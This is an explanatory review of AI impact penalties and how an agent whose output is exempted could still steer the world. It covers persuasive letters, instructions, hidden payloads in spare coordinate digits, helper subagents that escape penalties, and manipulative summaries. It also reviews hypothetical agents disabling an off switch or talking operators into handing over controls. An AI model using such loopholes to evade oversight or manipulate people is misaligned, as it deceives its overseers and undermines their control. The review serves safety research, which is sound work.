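# How a low-impact AI could exert influence through its exempted output: persuasion, instructions and hidden payloads

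## What an impact penalty is and why the output is exempted from it

An impact penalty is a term in the goal of an artificial intelligence (AI) agent that lowers the agent's score the more it changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties to get useful work out of a powerful system without first writing down everything people value. A powerful enough agent with the goal of making paperclips could take over mines and factories to make more paperclips. Any list of things it must not do will probably leave something out, but a general penalty for changing the world might cover what the list omits.

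Useful work also changes the world, so the penalty would apply to it too. Some designs therefore exempt the agent's output, which may be a written answer, a number or a plan. The agent is not penalized for anything that follows from its output, so an agent with a low impact in every other respect could still have a large influence through that output. Influence here means any difference the output makes to what people or machines do, or to what happens in the world.

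The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the wider family of ideas "domesticity". *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, describes a domestic AI as one whose goals limit the range of things it would interfere with. One example is an oracle, an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions.

### The penalty and the baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein were both at the University of Oxford, and their paper went online only in 2017. Their agent maximises

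U = u − μR.

Here u is the agent's active goal, such as filtering spam or curing someone's cancer. R is the penalty, which grows with the agent's impact, and the weight μ sets how heavily the penalty counts against success at the task. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper bound that the agent can easily get close to. Otherwise a big enough gain in u could outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact. An earlier sketch by Armstrong, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), uses about the simplest goal of this kind, in which u is 1 if the AI's work yields at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise.

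Measuring change requires a baseline to compare the world with. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews three possible baselines. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent all change, including changes that other people make. If it is the world in which the agent never acts, the agent may try to reverse its own past effects even where doing so causes harm. If it is the world in which the agent stops acting from now on, the comparison gives odd results in cases such as a self-driving car about to enter a bend, where doing nothing means a crash. Some form of inaction is still a common baseline, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026).

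Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the agent never starts as the baseline. The signal that starts the agent runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through and the agent runs, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the agent stays off. Since ¬X has a probability above zero, the agent can sensibly estimate what the world would look like if it had stayed off. The design also puts the agent in a sealed box. The box is meant to hide whether the agent is running, not to contain it, so that the agent's mere existence does not change what people outside do.

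Any event at all moves atoms around, so in full detail the world with the agent always differs from the world without it. To get around this, Armstrong and Levinstein describe worlds coarsely. They choose a huge number of variables, for instance the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and count two worlds as the same if every variable has the same value in both. Let V be one such complete set of values. The penalty is then

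R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|.

P(V|X) is the probability of V if the agent runs, and P(V|¬X) is its probability if the agent stays off. The "max" selects the V for which the two differ most. The agent estimates these probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables. If running the agent doesn't change the probability of any V, R is 0. This R is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't be more than 1.

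Using probabilities also limits the penalty to changes that the agent can foresee. In one of the paper's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of the apricots, and Alice wins the election. The breakfast had a large effect, but if the agent could not have predicted it, the probability of Alice winning was about the same with the agent on or off, so R stays low.

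### Why a smaller weight may not be enough

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a case in which people want the agent to have a large impact. An asteroid is heading for the Earth. People have a laser that could deflect it, but they do not know where to aim, so they ask an agent for the coordinates. The asteroid almost certainly hits if the agent stays off, and almost certainly misses if the agent runs and gives the right coordinates. R is therefore close to its maximum of 1, and an agent with a heavy penalty does better by giving no coordinates or wrong ones.

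A strict penalty can also lead an agent to undo the benefits of its own work. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the yearly number of deaths where it would have been without the cure.

An obvious response is to start with a μ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it step by step until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein do not think this is very safe, because nobody knows the right value or how fast to approach it. A million small steps could conceivably change nothing, and the next could skip the useful range and reach the dangerous one.

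Some invented numbers show how the useful range of μ can vanish. Suppose the agent can do nothing, with u = 0 and R = 0, follow a modest plan with u = 0.9, or follow a sweeping plan with u = 1 and R = 0.95, in which it takks control of everything that might get in its way. If the modest plan goes almost unnoticed, with R = 0.1, it scores best for any μ between about 0.12 and 9. Now suppose people notice anything the agent does and react to it, so that the modest plan has R = 0.9. It then beats doing nothing only if μ is below 1 and beats the sweeping plan only if μ is above 2, so no μ makes it the best option. As μ comes down, the agent switches directly from doing nothing to the sweeping plan at about 1.05.

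Armstrong and Levinstein regard this second situation as the central failure. The mere fact that an AI did something might make the news and affect economic policy, philosophy or later AI development. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* made much the same objection in 2013, arguing that people build an AI because they want something from it, so anything it produces will affect what they do next. The commenter also described a worse possibility, in which the agent makes the paperclip and then carefully takes over the world so that nobody ever finds out. Naiff and Goel add that the designers may not notice leaving the safe range, since the agent may foresee long-term effects that they do not.

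More recent work has made the tuning less crude. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the system runs, raising it after an observed harm and relaxing it after safe actions. This keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. However, the method needs some harms to learn from, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead drops the weight and ranks a low-impact term above the task, so the agent pursues the task only as far as the higher-ranked terms allow. This removes the risk of setting the trade-off wrongly, but if every useful action has some impact, the agent may be able to do very little.

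The loss of usefulness also appears in experiments with current language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one another, and some of the favours were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty on that harm cut the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours that the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. This is a milder case than Armstrong and Levinstein's, because the penalty applied to one known kind of harm and not to change in general. A commenter on Alexander Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* made the more general point that it is hard for one measure to be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan and still let the agent do something.

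### The exemption

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that people usually have a much clearer idea of the good they want from an AI than of all the harms they want to avoid. So one can keep the penalty strict and deliberately let the wanted thing through. The easiest version is to leave the agent's output out of the penalty. If the agent's message is O, the penalty becomes

R = max |P(V|X,O) − P(V|¬X,O)|.

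Both probabilities are now conditional on the content of the message, O. The penalty compares a world in which the agent runs and O is sent with a world in which the agent is off and the same O is sent anyway. The agent is penalized only for the remaining differences between the two worlds.

The design includes a second system that sends a random message when the agent is off. This message will rarely be sensible. If the laser's coordinates are two four-digit numbers, the system has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the right pair. For a 1,000-character letter using only 26 letters and a space, the chance of producing one particular letter is about 1 in 10^1431. The formula only requires the chance to be above zero, because P(V|¬X,O) concerns what would follow if the second system did produce the message.

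Odds like these create a problem of interpretation. If a well-argued letter arrives while the agent is supposedly off, it is far more likely that the agent started some other way, or that a person wrote the letter, than that random characters happened to spell it out. The definition therefore has to specify that the random system produced the message, because otherwise ¬X may no longer describe a world without the agent.

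The following illustration uses invented numbers. A town council is considering a bridge. If the agent stays off, the random system prints gibberish and the probability that the council builds the bridge is 0.05. If the agent runs, it sends the council a persuasive letter and the probability rises to 0.90. Let the only variable be whether the bridge exists. The plain penalty is

|0.90 − 0.05| = 0.85.

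For the conditioned penalty, suppose that the random system had by sheer luck printed the same letter. The council would have read the same words and found them just as convincing, so the probability of a bridge would again be 0.90. The penalty is

|0.90 − 0.90| = 0.

The agent has all but decided whether the town gets a bridge, and it pays nothing.

The figure of 0.85 depends on having a single variable. If one also records ten equally likely weather patterns that have nothing to do with the bridge, the probability of each combination of bridge and weather changes by only 0.085 (for example, from 0.005 to 0.09), so the largest difference falls to 0.085. Half the sum of the absolute differences stays at 0.85 or above however many variables one adds. The conditioned penalty is 0 with either measure, as long as the letter accounts for everything that changed.

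The zero penalty also depends on the readers being unable to tell which source wrote the letter. The box makes this plausible. In both worlds the council sees a coherent letter and presumably concludes that the AI wrote it, although in one world it was produced by chance. Suppose instead that a light on the box shows whether the agent is running, and that the council would give a chance string of characters less weight than advice from an AI. If the probability of a bridge after the lucky letter is then 0.40, the penalty is 0.50. It would count the influence the agent gains from being known as the author, but still not the effect of the words themselves.

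The penalty still applies to everything else the agent does. If the agent also broke into the town's bank accounts, the lucky letter would not account for the missing money, and R would go up. Armstrong and Levinstein present the exemption as a way to block the other ways an AI could have influence and confine the risk to the output. They call it an "unsafe output channel" and warn that it "does not make the message O itself safe".

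In the laser case, the exemption does what people want. The laser would also have deflected the asteroid if the random system had printed the right coordinates, so the agent can give them without being penalized. But even a pair of numbers could be harmful, depending on how the AI gets them. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), argued that people can build a safe oracle to solve the equations if they already have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid. If the AI has to work out the physics by itself, a "correct" coordinate could affect the world through some mechanism that nobody intended.

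Exempting only the message is also narrower than exempting everything that follows from the finished task. Arbital discusses the broader rule using an agent tasked with painting all cars pink. People should be free to notice their pink cars, so the effects of the paint would have to be exempt. But then the agent could use paint made of self-replicating machines, and their spread would be exempt too. The narrower rule would penalize the agent for releasing such machines itself, but not for sending someone instructions for making them.

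Armstrong wrote in *High impact from low impact* (2015) that the special channel "feels like cheating", and proposed splitting the laser's coordinates between two agents instead. Another option is to take a later announcement of success as given, rather than the message. Some penalties leave out people's reactions even without an explicit exemption.

### When an agent has a reason to use the channel

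An exempt channel gives an agent an opportunity for influence, but whether the agent gains anything from that influence depends on what u rewards. The effects of the message do not count towards R, so the message that maximises u − μR is also the one that maximises u, however large μ is.

If the laser agent can send text along with the coordinates, whether it gains by influencing people depends on its goal. Under the first goal, u is 1 if the coordinates are correct to within some margin and 0 if they are not. Correct coordinates give the maximum u whatever the operators do later, so the agent gains nothing by influencing anyone. Under the second goal, u is the probability that the asteroid misses the Earth. Coordinates alone give 0.97 (the numbers are again invented), because the operators might mistype them or fire too late. Adding an alarming note that gets the operators to hand over the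 firing controls raises u to 0.99. The penalty exempts both outputs, so the agent sends the note.

Penalizing the other routes makes the exempted channel more attractive by comparison. Suppose the agent could also seize the controls by breaking into the laser's computer, with u = 0.99 and R = 0.9. If μ is 1, the break-in scores 0.09, while talking the operators into handing them over scores 0.99. Arbital calls this pattern "nearest unblocked neighbor". When a penalty rules out the best plan, the new best plan may be a similar one that the penalty misses. Naiff and Goel similarly argue that an agent might get around penalties on gaining power by building a second agent to act for it, or simply by convincing a human to do so.

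A bound on u weakens the motive but does not remove it, since 0.99 is still better than 0.97. A commenter on *Superintelligence 14* recalls Bostrom's argument that even the goal of making exactly ten paperclips could lead an AI to cover the universe in computing equipment, because it could always become a little more certain of the count.

A goal that rewards only correct answers is safer in this respect, but it can still give the agent a reason to influence what people ask next. An agent that adds up its score over many questions gains when people ask easier ones. Arbital raises a similar worry about an agent that plans across several tasks and steers its programmers towards giving it tasks with a lower impact. The goal also gives the agent no reason to avoid harmful answers, since two equally correct answers get the same score even if one does damage when people act on it. However, deliberate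 influence requires an agent that can predict how its readers will react, which a program that only solves equations of motion cannot do.

An agent with the motive and the ability could use the channel in three main ways. It could persuade its readers, changing what they believe or want, as the letter to the council does. It could give instructions, so that people or machines carry out steps that the agent would have been penalized for taking itself. Or it could include a hidden payload, which is content that the overseers do not notice but another reader or machine can use, for example in the last digits of a coordinate given more precisely than the laser needs.

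## How penalties account for what people do in response

An impact penalty can leave out people's reactions to an agent even if none of the agent's output is exempt. Whether the penalty counts those reactions depends mostly on the baseline and on how the designer assumes people behave in the baseline world.

### One vase under two baselines

For an agent that acts many times in a row, "doing nothing" can mean two things. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The step-wise baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of the last one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the two in small simulated worlds.

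Suppose an agent moves a vase from a high shelf to a low table at step 1. At step 2 the agent does nothing, and a person who could not reach the shelf picks up the vase and breaks it. Suppose also that the penalty is an invented 1 point if the vase is in a different place from the baseline, and an invented 10 points if it is broken but intact in the baseline.

| Baseline | Penalty after step 1 | Penalty after step 2 | Total |
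|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 1 (in the baseline the vase is on the shelf) | 10 (in the baseline it is still on the shelf, intact) | 11 |
| Step-wise | 1 (in the baseline the vase is on the shelf) | 0 (in the baseline the person breaks it too) | 1 |

The inaction baseline penalizes the agent for what the person did. The step-wise baseline adds no penalty for the broken vase, because the agent did nothing at step 2 and replacing its last action with inaction gives exactly the same world. The agent would receive the same one-point penalty if it had moved the vase because it expected the person to break it.

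Researchers had a good reason to use the step-wise baseline anyway. In one of the simulated worlds, a vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, every penalty that counted gains as well as losses led the agent to take the vase off, collect the points and put it back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline. No penalty led to this behavior under the step-wise baseline.

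### Clinginess and its opposite

In 2018, Alexander Turner considered who should be penalized for an outcome, starting with a forest fire in California. An agent could light the fire, persuade someone to light it, unintentionally incite someone to light it, or set off a long chain of events that ends with someone lighting it. In each case there is a fire if the agent acts and no fire if it doesn't, so a simple comparison with inaction doesn't distinguish between the four cases.

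Turner then built a rule in stages, for one agent and one person. If the agent makes a single choice and stops, comparing the result with inaction is enough.

Next, Turner let the agent act repeatedly and let the person respond to its actions. The plain comparison now counts the person's change of mind against the agent. To fix this, he had the person in the comparison world, where the agent does nothing, behave as if they had seen it act. The person's reaction then occurs in both worlds and cancels out, much as the council's reaction to the lucky letter does in Armstrong and Levinstein's conditioned penalty.

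This remedy fails when the agent's earlier actions change what the person is able to do. Suppose the agent moves a vase and the person then breaks it. In the comparison world the vase never moved, so the person cannot break it in the same way. The vase survives there, and the agent is penalized for the person's decision after all. Turner therefore compared the result of stopping the plan after each step with the result of stopping one step earlier. His first version also counted accidents that never happen. An agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it would be penalized for a broken vase, because the vase would break if the agent stopped halfway. The final rule counts only effects that also occur when the agent carries out the whole plan.

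Turner intended this rule to penalize the agent for its own effects and not for the person's. The rule assumes that the agent can predict people perfectly and identify everyone who matters. Even with those assumptions, he saw a trade-off that he called potentially fundamental, though he thought he might well have missed a better formula. If the penalty counts everything people do afterwards, the agent can lower it by stopping them from doing things, which Turner called "clinginess". If the penalty leaves out people's reactions, the agent can lower it by getting people to cause the effects for it, for instance by threatening them. He later called this "scapegoating". Leaving reactions out is safe only if nobody can corrupt the people involved.

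Krakovna and colleagues tested for a simple form of clinginess in a scenario where a person is about to eat a dish of sushi when it reaches the end of a belt. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three measures they tried led the agent to take the sushi away. With the inaction and step-wise baselines, the agent left it alone. But the person eats the sushi regardless of what the agent does elsewhere, so the test provides little evidence about cases where people react to the agent.

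Victoria Krakovna, the first author of that study, also replied to Turner's analysis. She doubted that penalizing an agent for people's reactions must lead it to restrain them, because restraining people is itself a large effect. She thought the penalty might instead discourage the agent from unduly influencing people, which would be good. She suggested that the trade-off was between two baselines. The inaction baseline discourages manipulation but can lead an agent to undo its own work, and the step-wise baseline does the reverse. Turner answered that he did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to undo things. He also questioned the inaction baseline. If an AI did nothing, people would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another, so the baseline world might contain a different AI.

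Krakovna's reply is convincing for crude restraint, because locking someone in a room usually changes more than the person's reaction would have. The reply is less convincing for concealment. If a person would react strongly to some news, an agent that hides the news keeps that person's behaviour close to the baseline, and hiding it may incur very little penalty.

Turner also left open how a penalty could tell two cases apart without relying on human values. In one, an agent forces a person at gunpoint to break a vase. In the other, the agent does something ordinary, after which the person decides to break one. In both, the agent acts and then the person breaks the vase, so a rule that counts only the first case toward the penalty needs some account of which kinds of influence are acceptable, which definitions of manipulation try to supply.

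### Effects that arrive later

The step-wise baseline misses delayed effects of all kinds, including those that involve no people. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent did anything more.

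The usual fix is a rollout. After each action, the agent predicts what would follow from the actual state and from the baseline state if it did nothing further, and the penalty compares the two predictions. In the shelf example, a rollout that includes the person would add 10 points at step 1, as soon as the agent moved the vase. Rollouts can bring people's reactions back into the penalty, as far as the agent can predict them. If the agent's model leaves out the person's reaction, the broken vase still adds no penalty.

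Rollouts leave another gap, which Krakovna illustrates with a car. The agent accelerates toward a red light and a pedestrian, and will keep moving at a constant speed unless it brakes. It is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so braking does not reduce the agent's penalty and may even add to it. Under the inaction baseline, in which the car never moved, the agent has a reason to stop.

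A misleading message could work the same way. Once the agent has sent it, the reader's mistake is part of the default, so a step-wise penalty gives the agent no reason to send a correction. Vika favours a version of the inaction baseline for such reasons, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) recommends something similar. To keep the agent from undoing its task, the designer can reward every state where the task is still done (the vase is still off the belt), not just the moment of success.

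### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's own way out was to stop counting effects on the world. His measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals other than its task. The designer chooses a set of these auxiliary goals, which may have little to do with the task. Overman and Bayati give the penalty for taking action a in state s as

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

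Here a₀ is a baseline action, typically doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued only that goal. The sum runs over all the auxiliary goals. The agent's task reward goes down by this sum, divided by a scaling factor and multiplied by a weight.

In one of Turner's examples, a robot can knock over a bucket, which paints the next square, or walk into a closet through a one-way door. The four auxiliary goals are to have the square painted, to have it unpainted, to be in the closet and to be outside it. Knocking over the bucket puts one of the four out of reach, for an average change of 0.25. Entering the closet puts two out of reach, because the robot can no longer paint the square or get out, for an average change of 0.5. With Turner's scaling, a robot that gets 1 point for painting the square loses 0.5 to the penalty,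 so it paints the square and then stays where it is.

AUP does penalize some kinds of influence over people. If people become willing to do whatever the agent asks, the agent can achieve more goals, and AUP penalizes that increase because its formula uses the absolute value of the change. Naiff and Goel place AUP in the same family as relative reachability, an earlier measure that counts only losses of ability. Krakovna and colleagues tested both approaches in a world where the agent could disable its off switch. Under the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty counted both losses and gains.

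Influence that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged incurs no penalty. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, none of them about bridges, and the agent can reach a score of 0.2 on each. A letter that persuades a town council to build a bridge leaves all three scores at 0.2, so the penalty is 0. A letter that persuades the council to hand its budget to the agent might raise each score to 0.7, for a penalty of 1.5. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner accepts a similar limit for distant effects. If an agent's actions break vases on the other side of the planet, the damage will never show up in these scores.

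Even the penalty for taking the budget could shrink if the agent is already good at persuasion. Each Q is calculated as if the agent acts as well as it can from then on, so an agent that could win over the council at the next step already has almost all of that ability. If waiting one step reduces the value by 1%, the baseline score is 0.693 instead of 0.2. The penalty then drops from 1.5 to about 0.02, because it reflects a head start of one step rather than the size of the budget. That might still be too high in Turner's 2018 version, which measures penalties against a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip.

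### Helper agents

An agent may also get round AUP by building another agent. Stuart Armstrong gives a detailed example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot, A, is rewarded when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty measures changes in how quickly A could get a robot onto a red button. A builds a helper without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever serves A's goal, and attaches the legs only after programming it. At every stage A can still walk to the red button as fast as before, so the penalty stays at 0. From then on A does nothing, which incurs no penalty under the step-wise baseline, and the helper is free to act.

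Rollouts do not always close this loophole. A can program the helper to keep A's abilities the same as long as A behaves as the rollout assumes, and to act freely otherwise. This trick fails if the rollout assumes that A does nothing, because A really is doing nothing. The penalty then works like one with an inaction baseline, and the helper has to obey some restrictions. For example, it can walk close to the red button, where A would be penalized for going, but it generally cannot press the button.

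The helper escapes the penalty only if A gives up some control over it. If A could shout "go south!" and the helper would obey, the helper's position would count as part of A's own ability. Armstrong concludes that a helper lets an agent become stronger than the penalty is meant to allow, but not weaker.

One commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that the loophole exists because the penalty does not distinguish between humans and helpers. If so, an agent could be penalized more for gaining an obedient follower than for winning someone over to a cause. The follower adds to the agent's abilities by being willing to do whatever it asks next, while a convinced person who works for the cause without further instructions may add nothing. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody can program a person as exactly as Armstrong's agent programs its helper, where it can fix what the helper would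 do even in situations that never arise.

### Side effects on beliefs

Penalties of this kind mostly deal with physical changes, such as broken vases. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extend the idea to knowledge and beliefs. An epistemic side effect is a change in what someone knows or believes that the agent's objective did not explicitly specify. The agent might create a false belief by giving out misinformation, or by secretly changing something people had correct beliefs about. It might also leave people ignorant, for instance by moving objects to places people don't know about. True beliefs can do harm too. For example, a virtual assistant tells Bob during a pandemic that the mall is open, so he goes there and gets infected.

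Their method gives a robot a bonus at the end of its work, based on how well a person can be expected to do from that point on, given what the person has and has not seen. They tested it in a simulated kitchen, where the robot cooks a meal and leaves before the person comes in. The person can't see into closed cupboards. Without the bonus, the robot put everything in the nearest cupboard, and a person looking for the dishes in their old place lost 7 points. A person who would check only one cupboard never finished the task. In another test, the robot knocked over a "wet floor" sign, and the person slipped and lost 10 points. With the bonus, the robot put everything back where the person expected it, which lowered its own score by 4 points, and walked around the sign, which lowered it by 2. The person lost no points in any of the five tests with the bonus.

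A second version of the bonus, which assumed that the person could see everything, did not protect the person from the wet floor, so the robot had to take the person's limited view into account. Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand, which is much harder to do for real readers. They also note that the method cannot directly penalize a false belief. The belief matters only if it lowers the reward that the robot expects the person to get. The method can treat some influence as worse than other influence, but it does so by using an estimate of what people want, which Turner had hoped to avoid.

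### Penalties for language-model agents

The auxiliary scores in AUP are hard to compute for language-model agents. Overman and Bayati replace them with ratings from separate evaluators and penalize an action according to how far its ratings differ from those of a cautious baseline action. In one experiment, five smaller language models rated each option for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. This method can penalize an agent for a lie even if the lie adds nothing to the agent's abilities.

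They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and betrayal. In one game, the violation rate fell from 21.5% without the penalty to 12.7% with a lenient target, while the average game score stayed about the same (54.0 and 55.5). A strict target cut violations to 6.2%, but the score fell to 39.5. Such a penalty still depends on what the evaluators notice. If they rate a harmful action almost the same as the baseline action, only a very large penalty weight will stop it, and subtle persuasion could easily be such an action. The method also learns from harms observed after each action, but the effects of a false belief may take a long time to show.

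*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* stays closer to AUP but computes the penalty from what the agent believes about the world. One of the auxiliary goals can be that the off switch works. The agent would then be penalized for a message it expected to make an operator disconnect the switch, but not for changing the operator's mind about something that affects none of the auxiliary goals.

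Two recent benchmarks measure side effects without penalizing them. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents do damage while completing a harmless task, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Users may overlook the damage because the task appears to have succeeded. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses 201 tasks to test for "collateral damage", which it defines as changes outside what the user authorized. Sending an email that the user did not clearly ask for can count as collateral damage, but sending a requested email does not, even if it persuades its reader to do something the user never intended.

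## Persuasive and manipulative text

Anyone who asks for an email or a report specifies only part of what it will contain, and the writer decides the rest. Suppose the town council from the earlier example asks an AI agent for a one-page summary of a consultant's report on the bridge. The report has 20 findings and the page has room for six, which the agent can choose in 38,760 ways. Even if only one choice in a hundred makes an acceptable summary, the agent still has almost 400 to pick from.

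### How an acceptable answer can steer its reader

The agent can steer the council by choosing which findings to report. It might report that the bridge would save 12 minutes on an average journey but omit that it would ruin the ferry company. It can also use emphasis, giving the time saving a paragraph and the cost half a sentence. It can present a 30% chance of going over budget as a 70% chance of staying within it, which is the same forecast but sounds better. Order may matter too, because a busy councillor might read only the top of the page. The agent can also lie, for instance by writing that the ferry company supports the bridge.

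Checking each sentence against the consultant's report would catch only the lie, not the other methods. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a line that makes the same point about political chatbots: "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

An agent can persuade readers without a theory of rhetoric by writing many drafts, predicting how readers will react to each and sending the one it expects to work best. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of selection in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, as part of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after. In one condition, the model wrote at least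 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the participant's opinion most.

With two open-source models, this selection added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts were more alike, which left less to choose from. So the gain from selection probably depends on how much the acceptable drafts differ.

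### What counts as manipulation

Turner could not find a way to separate forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something ordinary that leads them to break it. A definition of manipulation would help draw that line and let a designer penalize manipulation without penalizing all influence. Simon (2026), *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them instead. This distinction works for plain lies and plain arguments, but it gives no clear answer for a one-sided summary, because the council can inspect the six findings on the page but not the 14 that the agent left out.

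In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier definitions and found that they depend on four things: whether the system has an incentive to change a person, whether it acts intentionally, whether it acts covertly, and whether the person is harmed. Their own definition uses the first three, so a system manipulates someone when it behaves as though it had an incentive to change them and were doing so intentionally and covertly. Because the definition depends only on behavior, it can be applied without settling whether a machine can intend anything. It also includes covertly steering someone for their own good, since it doesn't require harm.

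Nobody can apply this definition by looking at the text alone. Suppose the council's summary is entirely true but favours the bridge, and the agent that wrote it scores points if the council builds the bridge. That goal gives the agent an incentive to influence the council. If the agent regularly picks the findings that favour its side, it is acting as if it intended the effect, and because the council doesn't know, the summary is manipulative. If the agent states its goal at the top of the page, the influence is no longer covert and the same summary is not manipulative, even if the councillors vote the same way. If the same summary came from an agent that scores points for high reader ratings and has learned that readers like cheerful summaries, it probably wouldn't be manipulative either, because that agent has no incentive to change anyone's mind about the bridge.

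The philosopher Michael Klenk defends a different definition, the "indifference view". Klenk (2024), *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that has a particular goal and whose means are not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the person. The goal can be a function of the system, so nobody needs to intend anything. One of Klenk's examples is a video site's recommendation system, which picks whatever keeps people watching, whether or not they have a reason to watch it. Klenk also counts it as manipulation when a politician gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments win votes.

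The bridge summary is manipulative under this definition too, since the agent chose the findings because they would work. Admitting its goal at the top of the page would not change that. The cheerful summary from the agent that wants high ratings would probably also count, because the ratings explain its tone. Developers also train many language models partly on what people approve of, and Klenk accepts that the definition risks counting too many generative AI systems as manipulative. Klenk tentatively suggests comparing the method the influencer chose with the one it would have chosen to reveal reasons. For the bridge summary, someone would have to work out what a page written only to inform the council would contain.

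Another approach defines manipulation by its effect on the reader. In its simplest form, the agent has manipulated the council if the councillors vote differently from how they would after very long reflection. But this definition can count an honest summary as manipulation if the councillors misread it, and it does not count a lie that leads them to the conclusion they would have reached anyway.

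Some alignment researchers have discussed a more careful version that uses an idealized reader. This reader can split any question into parts and pass each part to a copy of themselves, who can do the same. The version compares the reader's answers when the agent takes its action with their answers when the agent does nothing and they receive a statement x instead. If the answers to a wide range of questions are about the same, the action had little influence apart from conveying x.

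In the council example, the test's result depends on what x is. If x is a plain list of the six findings, the test cannot detect selection, because the idealized reader has the same six findings in both cases. If x is the full consultant's report, the test can detect selection, but an honest one-page summary might also fail because it leaves things out. The test also compares conclusions the reader reaches after reflection, so a framing effect that would wear off with enough thought passes, even if it still sways the real councillors when they vote on Tuesday. And if x can be any statement, even force could pass, as in Turner's gunpoint case, as long as some argument would have left the person with the same answers.

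The definition from Carroll and colleagues is probably the easiest to apply to an exempted output, because the designers set the agent's goal and can check whether it rewards changing people. But none of these definitions covers every kind of influence. An honest, balanced summary could avoid being manipulative under all of them and still determine whether the town gets a bridge.

Experiments also suggest that text can change minds without intent. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations with people who believed conspiracy theories, an AI that was not instructed to persuade and only provided relevant facts and counterarguments lowered belief by 11.6 points. Its effect was not detectably different from that of a version that tried to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people talked to a voice AI about whether something went "too far" or "not far enough", on a scale from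 5 to −5. An AI with no side to argue moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough" compared with a control group, while an AI assigned the "too far" side moved people 0.38 points in the other direction. A definition that requires intent would treat those two conversations very differently, although the shifts were almost the same size.

### One written message

A written answer is usually a single message, but most of the recent experiments use conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues tested both in 2025, with some participants only reading a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI. A conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5. Those gaps are 41% and 52% of the message's own effect, so the message must have moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by a little over 10. The message therefore had about two thirds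 of the conversation's effect, even though the AI could not reply to objections.

The gap may be smaller than that. *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI and found no evidence that interaction, or tailoring a message to its reader, was much more persuasive than one generic message. The 2025 experiments were far larger than earlier comparisons, so they are better evidence that conversation adds something. Both results still suggest that static text is fairly persuasive by itself.

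Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, reports an effect of similar size from another experiment, with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy moved their views by almost 10 points. Some messages were labelled as written by an AI and others as written by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels made no difference to the effect. In the earlier bridge example, the conditioned penalty was zero only if the council reacted the same way whether the AI or chance had written the letter. This experiment gives some support to that condition, though it compared an AI with an expert rather than with chance.

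### Facts, accuracy and length

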